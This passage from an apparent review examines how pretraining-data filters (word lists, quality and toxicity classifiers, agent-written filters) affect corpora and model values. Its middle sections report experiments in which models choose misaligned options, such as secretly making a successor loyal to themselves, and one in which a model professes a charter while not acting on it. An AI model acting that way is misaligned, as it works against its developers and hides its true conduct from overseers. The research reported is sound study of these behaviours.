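|---|---|---|
| All sentences | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Sentences the sexual word list flags | 200 | 200 |
| Further sentences that only the second filter flags | 50 | 200 |
| Word list's share of flagged sentences | 80% | 50% |

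The list removes 2% of each group's sentences, but it accounts for 80% of the flagged text for one group and 50% for the other. A gap like the one between 76.8% and 48.5% could therefore arise even if the Shutterstock list removed no more text about transgender people. The guardrail figures have a similar problem because they come from the same preselected sentences. In the earlier test, which counted all mentions of named people, the list's removal rate was between 1.6% and 4.2%.

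The published figures also don't fit the paper's description of the set. If every sentence had triggered at least one of the four filters, the percentages flagged by each filter would add up to at least 100% for any group. For cisgender mentions, they add up to 77.3%. The team may have used different thresholds to select the sentences and to calculate the percentages, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

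The 99.3% for Central America, which the team presents as evidence of erasure, is weak evidence about how filters treat ordinary writing on the region until someone checks the sentences behind it. The paper gives no cause and no count of sentences for the region. A share as small as the 0.2% matched by Hatebase's slur list requires at least 400 or so sentences, so the result doesn't come from a handful of cases. The Shutterstock list, which is mostly sexual terms, matched nearly all of them, so the most likely explanation is sexual vocabulary. Pornography and escort sites often label people by nationality, and the UN's Central America includes Mexico. The team describes no removal of duplicates, so a few sites that repeat one template could supply most of the sentences. Reading 50 of them and counting the sites they came from would probably show whether this explains the figure.

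The team also ran the guardrails on 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged, taken from the same pages. Each guardrail labeled between 3,921 and 10,800 of them unsafe. Two-thirds of Llama Guard's unsafe labels concerned intellectual property or privacy, which none of the filters was designed to detect. Three-quarters of MD-Judge's concerned toxicity and the portrayal of groups, which three of the filters target.

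Finally, two linguistics undergraduates judged 500 sentences. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. They gave the same answer on 85% of sentences, but because both usually chose to keep, they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. The published figures imply chance agreement of about 72%, which gives:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.72) ÷ (1 − 0.72) ≈ 0.46

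That is moderate agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample over-represents sentences on which the systems disagreed, so 88.5% is not an estimate of how often filters are wrong across the web.

The students' reasons are more useful than the percentage. The most common reason for keeping a sentence, given for 76 sentences, was that it contained practical information. One of these, which Dolma's classifier had flagged, described how doctors examine warts. Other reasons are more debatable. The students wanted to keep 22 sentences to preserve the visibility of sex workers, but one of them was an advertisement for call girls in Hyderabad, which many builders would remove without hesitation.

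### Reasons to remove some of this text

*What's in the Box?* (Luccioni and Viviano, 2021) found a significant amount of hate speech and sexually explicit text in Common Crawl, even after filtering. A company building a homework assistant has an obvious reason not to train it on such text. Only training experiments can show whether removing it makes the model behave better.

Removing pornography could also help the groups whose pages it affects. In the sample Dodge and colleagues read, 78% of the removed pages mentioning "lesbian" were sexual or offensive. A model trained on all of them might associate the word mainly with pornography. The students in the 2026 audit had similar worries, and marked 41 sentences for removal because the text treated sex workers as commodities and 32 because it objectified people by race.

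Word lists are much less effective against stereotypes expressed in polite language. C4 had already been filtered with a word list when Dodge and colleagues counted the positive and negative words in its paragraphs that mention particular ethnic groups. Near "Jewish", 73.2% of these words were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab".

### Alternatives to removing the page

An engineer who keeps the word list can at least change the rule to remove a page only when listed words exceed some share of its text. This would stop penalising pages for being long. It would help less with the clinic's page on contraception, which is short and uses the word "sex" often because sex is its subject.

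A language model can judge context if given written instructions to keep health information, news and fiction that mention sex, but the audit gives reason not to expect too much from this. The guardrails are language models, yet two of them agreed with the Shutterstock list about as well as the two students agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.50 in each case. Either the list was often right or the guardrails react to the same words, and the audit doesn't show which. Builders would have to test the instructions on pages like the clinic's before relying on them.

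Engineers can also filter out individual tokens instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* by removing medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Filtering tokens reduced the models' medical ability as much as filtering documents did, with less damage to other abilities. The same may not hold for obscenity, but the method would let engineers keep the rest of a long article that has one bad paragraph.

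Down-weighting keeps a sample of doubtful pages. Meta reduced the share of arts and entertainment pages this way for Llama 3, and an engineer could do the same with pages that get middling toxicity scores. Down-weighting reduces the effect of a classifier's bias but doesn't correct it. Suppose the classifier gives middling scores to 40% of one group's pages and 5% of another's. Keeping one in ten of those pages removes 36% of the first group's text and 4.5% of the second's, so the first group still loses eight times as large a share.

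The remaining option is to keep every page and attach its scores, so that each developer can set a threshold and anyone can count the pages it would remove. Dodge and colleagues did something close to this by publishing C4 both with the word list applied (305 gigabytes) and without it (380 gigabytes), so storage is hardly an obstacle. Some institutions will not want to distribute pornography and hate speech, but they could publish the address of each removed page and the reason for its removal.

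## Testing whether filtering changes the values a model expresses

Removal counts for word lists and quality filters measure changes to a corpus, but they don't show whether a model trained on it answers differently. Testing that takes a controlled training experiment, and few researchers have come close to running one.

### The test and its cost

Suppose an engineer wants to know how filtering training data with a word list affects a model's answers about contraception. The engineer trains one model on the filtered corpus and another on the same corpus without that filter, keeping the model size, training settings and number of tokens the same. Both models then get identical post-training and the same questions, each in many wordings, because small models often change their answer when the wording changes. Any remaining difference between the models' answers comes from the filter or from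 chance.

Filtering shrinks the corpus, so the filtered model might do worse simply because it was trained on fewer tokens. To keep the token counts equal, *Alignment Pretraining* repeated randomly chosen pages from the kept text, filling a budget of 500 billion tokens with 453.5 billion distinct ones.

Chance matters because two models trained on the same data from different random starting points will score slightly differently. If σ is the standard deviation of scores between such runs, and the engineer trains n models with the filter and n without, then:

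smallest difference that stands out from chance ≈ 1.96 × σ × √(2 ÷ n)

If σ were 3 percentage points, for example, a difference would have to exceed 8.3 points to be detectable with one run of each kind, or 4.8 points with three of each.

Each 6.9-billion-parameter model in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 GPU hours, or $35,000, to train. Training six such models would cost $210,000 and test only one filter at one threshold, at a size well below that of commercial models. A company training at full scale is unlikely to pay for a second full run to measure the effect of a word-list filter.

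Cost can't fully explain this, though. Engineers routinely run the first half of this test when they compare filters on small models, as FineWeb's developers did, but they usually skip post-training and don't measure the values the models express. Very small models would also be poorly suited to such measurements because their answers are so inconsistent.

### Toxicity and quality filters

For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on variants of two English corpora. They varied the age of the text, the sources and the filters. One corpus was C4 without its word-list filter, and the other was the Pile, which combines 22 sources, including books, research papers and web pages.

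The paper filtered for quality with the classifier behind Google's PaLM model, which favours pages resembling Wikipedia, books and a few chosen websites. It filtered for toxicity with Perspective API. It tried several thresholds for each, as well as inverse filters, which remove the text with the best scores. It then fine-tuned every model the same way on question answering and on recognising toxic text. Some of the question-answering results for C4 are below.

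| Filter | Text kept | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, loosest threshold | 91% | +2.5% |
| Quality, strictest threshold | 46% | +0.7% |
| Toxicity, loosest threshold | 98% | +0.2% |
| Toxicity, strictest threshold | 61% | −2.7% |
| Inverse toxicity (least toxic text removed) | 92% | +1.7% |

Filtering also changed what the models wrote. Longpre and colleagues gave them prompts likely to draw out abuse and measured how often the continuations were toxic. Models trained on text with less toxicity wrote fewer toxic continuations, but they were also worse at recognising toxic text, which matters for a model that will moderate a forum. The quality filter made models more likely to write toxic text, which few engineers would expect. Books may be part of the reason, since they score high on quality and contain a lot of profanity and sex. But the inverse quality filter also raised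 toxicity, so the researchers could not fully explain the result.

Removing even small sources changed the toxicity measure. Removing Wikipedia, about 2% of the Pile, raised it by 4.2%, and removing books, about 7%, lowered it by 6.2%.

This is evidence that filters change how a model behaves, but it has weaknesses. The team ran each experiment only once because of the cost. Strict filters left less text to train on, which may explain some of the loss in question-answering ability. The team used Perspective API both to filter the training text and to score the models' output, so any kind of abuse it fails to detect would be missed at both stages. The experiments also did not measure opinions, and a model can be polite while taking either side on abortion.

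### Political stances in the data and in the model

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, measured models' opinions, but they compared existing models instead of training new ones. They chose OLMo 2, Falcon 2 and Pythia, three open models whose training data don't overlap. They drew at least 200,000 documents from each pretraining corpus and used a language model to label each one left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. In Dolma, OLMo 2's main corpus, 4.2% of documents leaned left and 1.5% leaned right.

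To find the models' stances, the team used 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, such as one calling for free childcare three days a week. Each model answered each statement 2,160 times, across different wordings and instructions. Its stance on a statement was:

stance = (times it agreed − times it disagreed) ÷ (times it agreed + times it disagreed)

The team combined these scores into scores for eight policy issues, including migration, welfare and the environment. It scored the corpora on the same issues by counting documents for and against each one. Across the pairs of models and datasets, the two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect match.

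That looks like strong evidence that models take their politics from their data, but the corpora are too similar to each other to show it. Dolma's stances correlate at 0.99 with those of RefinedWeb, the corpus behind Falcon 2. OLMo 2's base model, meaning the model before post-training, correlates at 0.88 with Dolma. Those two figures put a floor under the correlation between OLMo 2 and RefinedWeb, which was not in its training data:

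0.99 × 0.88 − √((1 − 0.99²) × (1 − 0.88²)) ≈ 0.80

So OLMo 2 would match a corpus it was not trained on nearly as well as its own. To test whether the training corpus caused the match, the team would have needed corpora with different politics, and these three hardly differ. A correlation over eight issues could also have other explanations, such as post-training data that lean the same way. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that it does not establish causality.

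Because the vast majority of documents are neutral, the classifier's mistakes on neutral text could produce much of the apparent left-right imbalance in Dolma. On a test set of news articles, it mislabelled 14.1% of neutral articles as left-leaning and 5.5% as right-leaning, a ratio of 2.6 to 1. In Dolma, the ratio of documents it labelled left-leaning to those it labelled right-leaning is similar, at 2.8 to 1. The team checked this result by counting pages from news outlets of known leaning, correcting for the larger number of left-leaning outlets on its list. After that correction, 59.3% of Dolma's pages from partisan outlets came from the left, or about 1.5 for every one from the right. Dolma probably does lean left, but less than the classifier's counts indicate.

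For someone building a pipeline, the more useful result is that the corpora had almost the same balance on these eight issues, even though different teams filtered them in different ways. Swapping one standard English pipeline for another may do little to a model's general politics. The choice of pipeline could still matter for subjects that a broad count misses, such as how pages discuss gay parents. The study also had no unfiltered web text for comparison.

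Some evidence hints that stricter filtering changes the mix of sources. In Dolmino, the smaller and more heavily filtered collection that OLMo 2 was trained on late in pretraining, 65.3% of the pages from partisan outlets came from left-leaning ones. Established news outlets supplied only 1% of Dolmino's right-leaning documents, down from 7% in Dolma. Nearly all the rest were blog posts, so a model trained on that mix would be exposed to conservative views mostly through less edited writing.

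### Removing and adding text about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* comes closest to the full test, because it varied the data, gave every model the same post-training and then compared their choices. It tested only whether stories and articles about dangerous AI teach models to behave like dangerous AI.

Researchers trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. They trained two more on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other. They then post-trained the models on 2.15 million example conversations, followed by pairs of better and worse answers. They tested the models on 4,174 scenarios with two options each, one of which was misaligned, meaning it went against what the developers intended. In one scenario, a model designing its successor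 can secretly make the successor loyal to it.

The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option on the 2,671 scenarios for which the researchers had written matching documents. The last two columns differ in the instruction given to the finished model.

| Pretraining text | Before post-training | After, told it is an AI assistant | After, told to be helpful, honest and harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
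| Ordinary web text | 45% | 41% | 34% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 12% | 9% |
| Text about AI removed, well-behaved AI added | 4% | 11% | 7% |

Before post-training, the filter lowered the rate by 14 points. Afterwards, the gap was 10 points with one instruction, 6 with the other and 4 with neither. The researchers trained each model only once, so a gap of that size could be partly luck. Adding good examples made a difference of 22 to 29 points after post-training, which is much harder to explain by chance.

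Filtering added almost nothing once the good examples were included. Depending on the instruction, the finished model with both treatments did between 3 points better and 2 points worse than the one with good examples alone. According to the paper, these small gains don't justify the complexity of filtering or the risk of losing useful text. An engineer worried about a harmful portrayal of some group therefore has reason to consider adding better text before removing more.

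The documents in the row for badly behaved AI made the model worse at first, but after post-training it did better than the model trained on ordinary text. The paper suggests that a model trained on many examples of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it, which fits the 2023 finding that models need some toxic text to recognise toxicity. But when the researchers added similar documents only near the end of pretraining, the harm lasted, at a rate of about 42% even when the model was instructed to be harmless. An engineer therefore can't safely predict how text will affect the finished model from its content alone.

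It is unclear how far these results extend to text about people. The added documents described situations much like the test questions. The improvement carried over to 1,503 scenarios for which the researchers had written no documents, but those were also about AI. Novels rewritten to include a kindly AI companion helped far less. Post-training removed most of the differences between the models on a personality questionnaire. The model seems to have learned something fairly specific about how AI systems behave from the added text, without changing its character in general.

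### Whether post-training overrides pretraining

Developers choose post-training examples with the model's behaviour in mind, so we might expect those examples to decide its values whatever the web text contained. The best evidence for this comes from *Value Drifts*, by Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025). They fine-tuned four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, each on two popular sets of example answers, and saved copies during training. They asked each copy 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration, and had GPT-4o label the answers as supporting, neutral or opposed. Its labels matched the researchers' own in 92% of the cases they checked.

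The models' stances shifted early in training, toward those in the training examples. WildChat, a set of real conversations with a chatbot, is 72.3% neutral on these topics, and training on it raised the smaller Llama model's share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points. Most of that change came in the first tenth of training. Alpaca, a synthetic set in which 67% of the relevant answers are supportive, barely changed the neutral share but raised the supportive share by 15 points. The makers of these sets wanted to teach models to follow instructions, not to pass on opinions about immigration.

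The next stage, preference optimisation, trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. It usually changed the models' stances only slightly, because the two answers in a pair tend to differ in style but take the same side. There were exceptions, such as one method that raised support for climate action by 27 points. When the team built pairs that took opposite sides, some methods changed the models' stances considerably.

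Other work shows that post-training moves models away from what they learned in pretraining. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that post-trained models matched people's behaviour less well than their base models in almost every direct comparison. Even post-training with no ethical purpose can change how a model behaves. According to *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), training models to reason through problems changed how often they refused requests, wrote toxic text or relied on stereotypes, partly undoing earlier post-training.

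None of this tests filtering, because Bhatia and colleagues started from finished base models and explicitly left pretraining's share of the effect for later work. Llama and Qwen come from different companies and were pretrained on different corpora, but both became more neutral on immigration after training on WildChat, so any stance they had from pretraining was easy to change. That doesn't show that two versions of Llama, pretrained with and without a word-list filter, would take the same stance on every subject after the same fine-tuning.

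Some effects of pretraining clearly survive later training, such as the 22 to 29 points in *Alignment Pretraining*. The age of the pretraining text also has a lasting effect. Longpre and colleagues pretrained models on web text up to 2013, 2016, 2019 or 2022, then fine-tuned them on news, science and Twitter tasks from particular years. Each year of mismatch between the pretraining text and the test lowered scores by about 0.4 points, even when the fine-tuning data came from the same year as the test. A year's mismatch in the fine-tuning data lowered scores by 2.8 points, about seven times as much.

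Post-training can bring out differences that were hard to see before. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) compared ordinary pretraining with a recipe that includes text about a well-behaved assistant from the start. On a test of risky AI behaviour, the two models differed by 2.8 points at the end of pretraining and by 18.2 after matching post-training. That post-training was designed to draw out the assistant's character, so ordinary post-training might reveal less. Still, an engineer who tests only base models could wrongly conclude that a change to the data had no effect.

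The result seems to depend on whether the post-training examples address the behaviour being tested. In *Alignment Pretraining*, the safety examples mostly concerned abuse and dangerous requests, while the test was about deception and the pursuit of power, so post-training included little about the behaviour that pretraining had influenced.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, studied what happens when the examples do address it. They used midtraining, a late stage of pretraining on selected text, and invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained one model, with 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about a charter for sharing work fairly, then taught it the task with 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the cheapest. When the two choices later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90%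 of the time. When the team repeated the experiment with 164 of the examples (2%) changed to favour the cheapest crew over the fair one, the rate fell to 13%.

The second model still endorsed the charter about as often as the first when asked about its principles. A survey of its opinions would not have detected the change, so a test of filtering should have models make decisions as well as answer questions.

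The effect also depended on the post-training method. In a smaller model, training on text about the charter raised charter-following by 34% when post-training used example answers, but by only 8% when it used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct choices. Most of these results come from single runs in one invented setting, and the team expects AI companies to have better methods. According to Baines and colleagues, OpenAI researchers found in March 2026 that the effects of midtraining tended to disappear when models learned to reason, while Anthropic researchers found in May that such effects could last through reinforcement learning.

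The most plausible interpretation is that pretraining gives a model default values, which persist where post-training is absent or ambiguous but change quickly where it conflicts with them. If a developer's post-training examples include a few hundred careful answers about contraception, those answers will probably determine the model's stance on it. On subjects and in languages that the examples don't cover, the web text and how it was filtered have more influence.

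### Which outcomes the evidence covers

Whether filtering matters also depends on what a builder means by values. A model's skill with a dialect, its knowledge of a group, its default stance and its conduct are separate outcomes, and post-training may fix some more easily than others.

| Outcome | Example | Nearest experiment that varied the text | Tested after chat post-training? |
|---|---|---|---|
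| Skill with a dialect | Predicting a tweet in African American Language | FineWeb against FineWeb-Edu | No |
| Knowledge | Answering questions about medicine | Longpre and colleagues, removing whole sources | No, only after fine-tuning on question answering |
| Default stance | Taking a side on same-sex marriage | None that varied a filter | No |
| Conduct | Writing abuse, or deceiving a developer | Longpre and colleagues; *Alignment Pretraining* | Only for text about AI |

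The most direct evidence is about dialect. FineWeb-Edu's filter made a model worse at African American Language. Longpre and colleagues also cite warnings from two 2021 studies that attempts to reduce models' toxicity, including by filtering data, can make them worse at the language of under-represented communities.

Knowledge is harder to trace to a single source. Removing PubMed, a collection of medical papers, from the Pile lowered scores on biomedical questions by 5.8%, but removing the Pile's general web pages, which come from Common Crawl, lowered them by 4.6%. Those pages evidently contain much medical knowledge too, so losing one specialised source does not remove a subject. A filter that cuts a subject from the general web could therefore remove more knowledge than its name suggests.

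Post-training is least likely to repair these two outcomes. A few thousand example answers can teach a model to be respectful about a community, but they are unlikely to teach it how that community talks. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) argues that no amount of post-training can draw out an ability the model never acquired in pretraining. The argument concerns abilities in general, and nobody has tested it on a filtered dialect. A developer could add dialect text to the post-training data, but that would mean putting back what the filter removed.

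The most heated public argument about filtering concerns its effect on a model's default stance, which is also where there is the least evidence. In the closest experiment, extra training on Chinese state-scripted news made Llama 2 more favourable to the Chinese government, but that experiment added text rather than removing it. *Alignment Pretraining* changed a far larger share of its text than C4's word list did by removing African American English, so an effect in the first case is weak grounds for expecting one in the second.

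A builder who can't afford six full training runs could add the removed pages at the end of training instead. The builder would continue training one copy of a finished base model on a sample of the pages the filter removed and another copy on the same amount of text the filter kept, then post-train both the same way and compare their answers and choices. In *Alignment Pretraining*, one billion tokens of extra training, half of them from new documents, were enough to change behaviour after post-training. That is about 0.2% of the model's earlier training data.

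In that study, text added late in training affected the base models more than the same kind of text spread throughout pretraining, so this shortcut will probably exaggerate the filter's effect. A clear difference between the two copies would justify paying for the full test. If they give the same answers about contraception, the filter probably isn't changing the model's stance on it, though the model may still have lost some skill with a dialect that takes far more text to learn.

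## Who makes the choices and on what grounds

Few teams train a pair of models to test how a filter affects their values, so most choose the filter's threshold on other grounds. The best evidence about those grounds comes from interviews with people who built well-known datasets.

### Interviews with 18 dataset creators

Between July and September 2022, Orr and Crawford interviewed 18 dataset creators by video for about an hour each. They approached the makers of the most cited datasets of the time and found others through personal contacts. Of the 18 datasets discussed, only C4 and Common Crawl are large collections of web text. The rest include language tests, film ratings and labelled videos.

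Most of the creators worked at universities or nonprofits. Employees of private companies were generally reluctant to talk, which the researchers attribute to commercial secrecy. The people who set thresholds for the largest commercial models are therefore mostly missing from the study.

Many dataset creators started by trying to collect as much data as possible, and several expected the good data to outweigh the bad. They rarely looked at what they had collected. A C4 creator said that at some point a dataset "becomes too large to audit, especially via manual means". One person reading a page a minute without a break would need almost 700 years to read C4's 365 million pages, but creators could still have read a sample. Kreutzer and colleagues found 15 wholly unusable collections by having volunteers read about 100 lines of each.

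Time and staff were short as well. The C4 creator described looking for the "fastest way to satisfy these constraints". At Common Crawl, an engineer named Nagel was the only person with the technical skills to collect the data and prepare it for release. Nagel had to choose tasks that took little time, so bigger problems waited. Nagel also preferred improving future crawls to cleaning old ones, but engineers still train on the old ones. CuraWeb, for example, draws on twelve years of crawls. Nagel's priorities in 2022 thus affected the raw material for most open training corpora.

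Creators also relied on other people's checks. A member of the team behind TweetEval, a set of tests built from tweets, said the team hadn't looked for bias in most of the datasets it combined because they were already published. Another creator considered heavily cited benchmarks "implicitly community vetted", although a citation count mainly measures how many people know of a dataset.

Google made C4 for T5, a model that nine people built. C4's creator said that "none of us was the dataset person", and nobody on the team had the job of making the data as good as possible. The creator said the project's goals and constraints had produced a pipeline that "feels kind of bad and wrong in certain ways".

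### The low status of data work

A team might have no dataset person partly because the work brings little credit. For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 people in India, the United States and Africa who were building AI for uses such as cancer detection and lending. The title quotes a healthcare practitioner in India. Work on models brought publications, citations and jobs, while data work was hard to track and often rushed. University courses used clean, ready-made datasets, so practitioners had little training in building their own.

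Neglecting data led to "data cascades", the researchers' term for data problems that cause further trouble later in a project. Of those interviewed, 92% had experienced at least one. Some cascades took two or three years to appear.

Published papers show a similar preference. In *Do Datasets Have Politics?* (2021), Scheuerman, Denton and Hanna analysed 114 papers on image and video datasets from 1994 to 2020. Of these, 97 also presented a new algorithm. On average, 41% of a paper's paragraphs described the dataset, but most papers were close to 0% or 100%. The researchers concluded from the papers' language that dataset makers valued efficiency over care, universality over context, impartiality over stating their own standpoint, and model work over data work. The paragraph counts are firmer evidence than these conclusions, which depend on how the researchers interpreted the wording.

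Little had changed by the winter of 2023–24, when Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues interviewed 30 curators for *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024). One called data "a second-class citizen in ML research". Another had never heard their team discuss whether a dataset had to be fair. A third described quality filters removing African American and Hispanic American vernacular, the effect that Dodge and colleagues had measured in C4's word list. All 30 had worked on a dataset intended to be fair, so the average curator probably thinks less about such losses.

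### How far the findings apply to text

Much of this evidence concerns images or small labelled datasets.

| Study | Sample | How much concerns text |
|---|---|---|
| Orr and Crawford | 18 creators, 2022 | 2 of 18 datasets are large web-text collections |
| Sambasivan and colleagues | 53 practitioners, 2020 | 5 people worked on language |
| Scheuerman and colleagues | 114 papers, 1994–2020 | None |
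| Zhao and colleagues | 30 curators, 2023–24 | Part: language, vision and mixed datasets |

Image datasets usually need people to label each picture, so many of the findings concern how curators recruit, pay and instruct those people. These findings hardly apply to a pretraining corpus, where nobody labels most of the pages and much of the judgement goes into filters. The 92% figure doesn't apply either, because it covers failures, such as a traffic camera shifting in the wind, that have no close equivalent in web text.

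The findings about incentives are more likely to apply, because text and image researchers often publish at the same conferences and work for the same companies. The T5 team's experience is consistent with them, and so is *Advancing Data Equity* (2025), a survey of people who work on language technology. It reports that 76.6% of respondents had collected or annotated training data, but only 23.4% had worked on reducing bias in it. The survey was small, however. Its percentages fit a sample of 47, in which case the 23.4% would be 11 people.

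Data work on text has probably gained status since these studies. FineWeb and DCLM became prominent as datasets in their own right, and companies' secrecy about their data also suggests they consider it valuable. Data engineers at leading labs in 2026 may be well paid and highly regarded, but none of these studies included interviews with them.

### Benchmark scores and cost

Benchmark scores are the most respectable reason for choosing a filter. Ziems and colleagues note that DCLM's makers chose their type of quality classifier because it led to higher scores on tests such as MMLU. Engineers who disagree about a rule can also use scores to settle the matter without much compute, by training a small model on each version of the data and comparing the results.

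The drawback is that engineers have little reason to examine anything the tests leave out, and the tests used for C4 left out sex. Zamir, who helped make an image dataset and a video dataset, told Orr and Crawford that when people see a goal post, "they're going to fixate on that goal post". Reviewers reinforce this focus by expecting new models to be tested on the same benchmarks as earlier models, even when those benchmarks are outdated.

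Cost determines which options a team considers. The makers of a video dataset of people assembling IKEA furniture wanted a balance of men and women, but they were short of time and money and didn't want to discard recordings, so they kept a set with too many men. In text pipelines, cost is a reason to run a small classifier instead of a large language model over billions of pages. In *The Grind for Good Data*, Cha, Oh and colleagues (2022) interviewed 19 practitioners who built labelled datasets and found that they repeatedly traded cost against consistency and validity.

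A cheap filter can still be a reasonable choice, but it causes problems when a team forgets that it chose the filter for its low cost. Someone with more money and a different purpose may later copy the filter, assuming that its makers tested it against better ones.

### Legal advice

Lawyers mostly influence which sources a team may use and what it may release. Google's legal department would not let the T5 team publish C4, only instructions for rebuilding it from public data. According to C4's creator, Google didn't want to be "ever saying this web content is better than this web content". Using C4's filters means making that judgement about every page, but under this arrangement other people would run them to produce the files.

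Legal compliance also affects which pages reach a pipeline. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the EU's AI Act, states that the company's crawler is designed to obey site owners who forbid crawling for training. Following this rule is fair to publishers, and an engineer who does so has no political aim, but it can increase the proportion of government-controlled news in a corpus, as the fall in pages from independent news outlets suggests.

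OpenAI also uses a US government list of markets notorious for counterfeiting and piracy to help decide which sites to exclude. Officials wrote the list for trade policy, not to select training data, much as Shutterstock wrote its word list for a search box. Reusing the government list is easier to defend because OpenAI wants to avoid sites that repeatedly infringe copyright, which is close to what the list records. But an American trade office's judgement can still affect what a model used worldwide learns from a foreign site.

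Curators may also struggle to work out what the law allows. One curator interviewed by Zhao and colleagues spent two years downloading material by hand because the source didn't allow scraping. Another found that French privacy law prevented the release of a clinical dataset. A third consulted an intellectual property lawyer, which the researchers note may not be feasible for everyone. To be safe, some curators collected only royalty-free or Creative Commons images.

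### Inherited defaults

Engineers also keep settings because an earlier project used them. *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025) notes that many web corpora have relied heavily, and some entirely, on lists of blocked words and rules about a text's form. Software toolkits make such rules easy to reuse. *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* (2025), on an Indian language model, describes using ready-made filters from NVIDIA's toolkit on both English and Indic text. One of these filters checks average word length. Gopher's version of this rule, written for English, accepts averages of 3 to 10 characters. Malayalam often expresses in one word what takes several in English, so limits that suit English could remove good Malayalam pages unless engineers adjust them.

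Tests can become defaults too. DCLM introduced its core score in 2024 to compare datasets. In 2025 Andrej Karpathy released NanoChat, a small training project whose leaderboard ranks models by how quickly they reach a set core score. Replacing FineWeb-Edu with ClimbMix, a corpus from NVIDIA, cut training time there by about 27%, so the score became a reason to prefer one corpus to the other.

In *AutoData*, Meng, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) ran automated searches in which AI agents wrote rules for selecting text. In half of the searches, the agents' only measure of success was the core score. The researchers compared the results with a retrained version of DCLM's classifier, which used the same examples of good text that DCLM's makers had picked.

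Each project had good reason to adopt the score, because results on a shared test are easy to compare. But within two years, 22 tasks chosen to compare datasets were guiding a program that selects documents for training models. An engineer who adopts the resulting rule also adopts those tasks as the definition of useful text, perhaps without seeing the list.

### AI systems that write filters

Language models were already grading pages for Llama 3 and FineWeb-Edu, but people wrote the instructions. In *AutoData*, an agent writes the program that selects the text. The program can use features such as each document's length, topic, repetitiveness and how easily a small model predicts it. After each attempt, the system trains four small models on the selected text and returns their average score, and the agent revises the program.

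Meng and colleagues used agents built on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro to produce 1,200 candidate programs. Each small model took about ten minutes on one GPU, and testing all the candidates took roughly 800 GPU hours. FineWeb's developers used about 80,000 GPU hours on their roughly 70 models, which were much larger.

Each method kept about 2.6% of the 553 million documents in ClimbMix, a dataset NVIDIA had already filtered. The table shows the average core scores, out of 100, of models with 1.3 billion parameters.

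| Way of selecting documents | Core score |
|---|---|
| Agent's program, written to raise the core score | 27.3 |
| Agent's program, written to improve prediction of text | 26.5 |
| Random choice | 26.1 |
| Mix of topics chosen by a statistical model | 25.7 |
| Filter based on predictability | 25.4 |
| DCLM's classifier | 24.7 |

The agents beat all the methods that people had designed, but so did random selection. ClimbMix had probably lost most of its junk already, so further filtering mainly reduced its variety. The best program beat random selection by 1.2 points, but its scores varied by about 1.3 points between runs, so luck could explain the difference. The result is stronger evidence that agents can do this work than that their filters are much better than no further filtering.

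The winning program takes half its documents at random. It scores the other candidates on their form and predictability, then raises or lowers each score according to the average score of documents stored nearby in the same file. A page like the clinic's could therefore be left out because of the documents around it. The program includes this rule because programs that contained it scored well. The rule may work because neighbouring documents have something in common, but an engineer would find it hard to justify to the clinic.

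In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at agents' reasons. They mainly tested how agents select image-and-text examples for later training, not web pages for pretraining. Each agent had ten attempts to choose 10,000 examples from 665,000 and had to write a note on each attempt. The best agent's selection averaged 33.7 on the tests, compared with 33.3 for the best published method of selecting that many examples.

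The agents' notes often gave vague aims, such as more diversity, without evidence that the next change would serve them. In one session that Kang and colleagues published in detail, a language model labelled five of the ten attempts as shallow, meaning small adjustments with weak reasons. An agent can therefore record all its choices without explaining them. Agents explored more widely when they had to cite a published method and adapt it each time.

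*DataChef* (2026) goes further by training a model to write complete data recipes for adapting language models, a job human experts usually do. In all these systems, people still choose the tests, the pool of text and the information available to the agent. If a team adopts them, its engineers will spend less time setting thresholds, and their choice of tests will matter more. For instance, adding a test of health questions to the search could lead the agent to keep pages on contraception.

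### How much freedom engineers have

Some dataset creators say they had little choice. A member of the team behind YFCC100M, a large collection of photos and videos, told Orr and Crawford, "We were navigating a narrow path." Lawyers restricted what the team could publish. Other creators had to meet company schedules or conference deadlines. A curator in the study by Zhao and colleagues described fights with clients who saw no reason to care about the last 1% of their customers.

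Other creators acknowledged that the decisions were theirs. Orr and Crawford agree, and see talk of a narrow path as partly a way to shift responsibility to lawyers and users. They also found that company lawyers rarely examined the details of a dataset. A lawyer can forbid a release without choosing the language threshold or the word list.

Pipelines are better evidence of how teams make these choices than anyone's account of them. In 2024, the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM teams both wanted higher benchmark scores but defined good text very differently. The FineWeb-Edu team defined it as school material, and the DCLM team as text like an assistant's answers. If outside pressure fixed the settings, teams with such similar aims would have chosen similar ones. The CuraWeb team also changed rules that most teams inherit.

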